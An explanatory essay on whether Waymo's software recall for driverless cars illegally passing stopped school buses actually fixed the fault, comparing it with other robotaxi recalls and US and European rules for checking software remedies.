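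Also on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The agency listed only this incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but thought others very likely, given how far the cars drive.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee approved a *hotfix*, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo tested it and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. With the hotfix, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The same release included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

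The Austin school district was not satisfied, and its lawyer wrote on 20 November that Waymo's cars had committed five violations since the company's letter of 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is weak evidence against the hotfix, because some cars did not have it until 17 November, but the later violations are stronger evidence. The district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year by 1 December, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, and 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News. Allowing for the Christmas holiday, that is roughly one a week both before and after 1 December. The numbers are small, but they don't show an obvious improvement.

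Waymo said in early December that it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not grant the district's request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it filed recall 25E-084 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the hotfix. Waymo reported that the fault had caused no collisions.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a *recall query*, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. In a recall query, NHTSA examines whether a remedy was adequate, which can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It kept the total number confidential.

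Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses. It also said it had received no citations since March, but that claim covers only citations related to school buses, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

### What the timing proves

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the update, but this does not prove that the fault described in the recall remained. On 12 January, for instance, the car stopped and stayed stopped until a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Other incidents may have come from a separate weakness or a later release. The NTSB is also investigating a violation on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

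The update could have been effective even if most of the incidents happened after it, because the cars drove much further after it than before. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the hotfix, and the fleet drove some 18 million miles in that time. Over the following year, the fleet drove around 130 million miles during about 33 weeks of school, at an average of 4 million miles a week. Even if the update had cut incidents per mile by 80%, more would have happened after it than before.

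Waymo's reply makes the November update look worse. If the incidents stopped in March along with the citations, those after the update all happened within about 12 school weeks. The fleet drove perhaps 36 million miles in that time, only twice the distance it drove before the update. For most incidents to fall in that period, the rate per mile must have stayed above half its earlier level.

These are rough estimates, and the count may be biased in either direction. More people were watching for Waymo cars near school buses after the investigation opened, which would have raised the later numbers. But NHTSA asked Waymo for incidents going back three years. If its count includes some from before the August release, the earlier total is too high and the comparison understates the difference.

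Waymo's claim still deserves some weight. About 20 weeks of school passed between the end of March and the recall query. If violations in Austin had continued at one a week, Waymo would almost certainly have received a citation, provided that the district's cameras and police worked as before. The cars probably did improve, but the improvement seems to have come mostly from something Waymo did after the update it had presented as the remedy.

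NHTSA may already have the data to settle this. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked for the exact software version in each incident, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and every related design change, including those planned for the next 120 days. Failing to answer can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA could use the answers to calculate violations per encounter for each software version, which would be much more informative than comparing incident counts before and after a date. Waymo could publish the same figures.

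### Other recalls

| Recall | Fault | All cars updated by | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 258 vehicles | Braking too hard without need | 7 November 2024 | Company data showed that the problem had been resolved |
| Waymo, 1,212 vehicles | Hitting chains and gates | 26 December 2024 | NHTSA closed its investigation |
| Waymo, 3,067 vehicles | Passing stopped school buses | 17 November 2025 | Most incidents NHTSA identified came later |
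| Waymo, 3,871 vehicles | Entering freeway construction zones | 29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November |

Zoox's recall is the best example of a remedy that worked. Its cars sometimes braked sharply for no good reason, and vehicles behind ran into them. NHTSA opened an evaluation in May 2024 and asked for data on every braking event above a set threshold. It concluded that the braking had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. After the update, Zoox presented data showing that the problem had been resolved, and the agency closed the case in March 2025, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025).

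This evidence is stronger than a lack of citations because the cars record their own hard braking, so nobody on the street has to notice and report it. Hard braking is also common enough for a change to show up fairly quickly, and NHTSA waited almost five months after the update before closing the case. However, the data came from Zoox, and the agency's closing summary gives no before-and-after numbers.

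The evidence on collisions with chains and gates is more mixed. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that its update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but it did not promise that they would stop. The last collision it listed happened on 11 December 2024, while it was still installing the update. NHTSA closed its wider investigation of Waymo in July 2025, citing two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

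The freeway faults show that a fix for one case may not cover the next. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. The California DMV pointed out to KQED that the incidents that began in October followed these "corrective actions".

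A worn brake pad has one correct replacement, but a car that misreads construction zones may have several weaknesses, and an update may fix only the one that engineers have found. Engineers can test the update by replaying road closures that have already caused trouble, but road crews will set out their cones differently at later ones.

### What the law asks of an update

American law leaves the choice of remedy largely to the company. A manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that one exists, and repair it free of charge. NHTSA does not approve the remedy first. Because the five days start only when the company decides there is a defect, Waymo could finish updating its cars' software for chains and gates in December 2024 and file the recall the following May. Waymo had also fixed the fault with police hand signals before it filed that recall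 in November 2026, according to Rivers.

The company must then file eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in a letter about another recall. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, and don't show whether it works. The count is useful when thousands of owners have yet to visit a dealer, but a robotaxi company can report 100% completion straight away.

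If a remedy proves inadequate, NHTSA can hold a hearing and order the company to provide a better one. When a repair fails, the law also provides for replacing the vehicle or refunding the buyer. These two options protect people who have bought a defective car, but they have very little effect when the company owns every vehicle, because it would be refunding itself.

Before selling a vehicle in Europe, a manufacturer has to prove that it can manage software updates. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires a certified *software update management system*, a set of procedures for planning, checking and recording updates. The certificate lasts three years. The manufacturer must know which software is in each vehicle, confirm that an update is compatible, and assess whether it affects anything the authorities approved. The vehicle must accept only genuine updates. If an installation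 fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

If a software update affects nothing in the vehicle's type approval, the manufacturer records its reasons and can release it. If the update does affect the type approval, the manufacturer must tell the approval authority, which may accept revised documents or require new tests before it extends the approval. A change large enough to create a new type of vehicle needs a new approval. A correction to how a driverless car behaves around school buses would probably affect the type approval, because the EU's approval rules cover how the system drives.

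The European system makes it harder to release a bad update by accident, but it can also delay a good one. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular fix will work.

California lets companies install new software without amending their permits, but a company with a deployment permit must send the DMV a copy of any defect report it files with NHTSA about its driving system. The DMV has much more control after it restricts a permit. Waymo must convince the department that its corrective action works before it can return to California's freeways, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

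### Who should decide that a fault is cured?

Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct each of its recalls, and the company decided when its remedies were ready. Waymo has the best data and the engineers to interpret it, but it also loses money every day its cars stay off a road. The school bus and freeway recalls both suggest that it declared the problem fixed too early.

An alternative is independent retesting. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and let it fly again 20 months later, after the agency's own pilots had tested the corrected software. For driverless cars, an outside laboratory could test each major fix on a set of scenarios hidden from the company, so that the company could not tune its software to the test. The laboratory would still need a realistic simulator and people who understand the system.

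Retesting would also take time, and vehicles would keep driving with the old fault until it was finished. At the rate of citations in autumn 2025, a four-week check before the hotfix would have led to about seven more citations. An urgent fix should therefore go out as soon as the company has tested it. The independent check should follow, with service limited until the results are in.

Waymo already uses limits like this. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road. The same day, the company barred its whole fleet from driving when and where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy while the company developed a final one. Waymo did much the same for freeways but not for school buses. The limit Austin wanted for school buses would have kept the cars off the road from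 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., just over eight hours a day.

A limit also needs a condition for lifting it. If a regulator wants 95% confidence that an update has cut violations by at least 90%, the fleet must drive without a violation for as long as the old software would have taken to cause 30. At the rate of citations in autumn 2025, that is about 18 weeks of school. Waymo filed its recall 23 days after finishing the update. Even if there had been no violations in that time, the record could have shown only that the rate had fallen by roughly half.

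The same problem applies to freeways. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and its November recall lists no incidents before October, so a regulator who watched for a month might well have declared the fault fixed. A regulator would do better to count the construction closures that the cars handle correctly than to count weeks. The DMV could first allow freeway trips with an employee in the driver's seat, and allow trips without one only after the cars had handled enough closures unaided.
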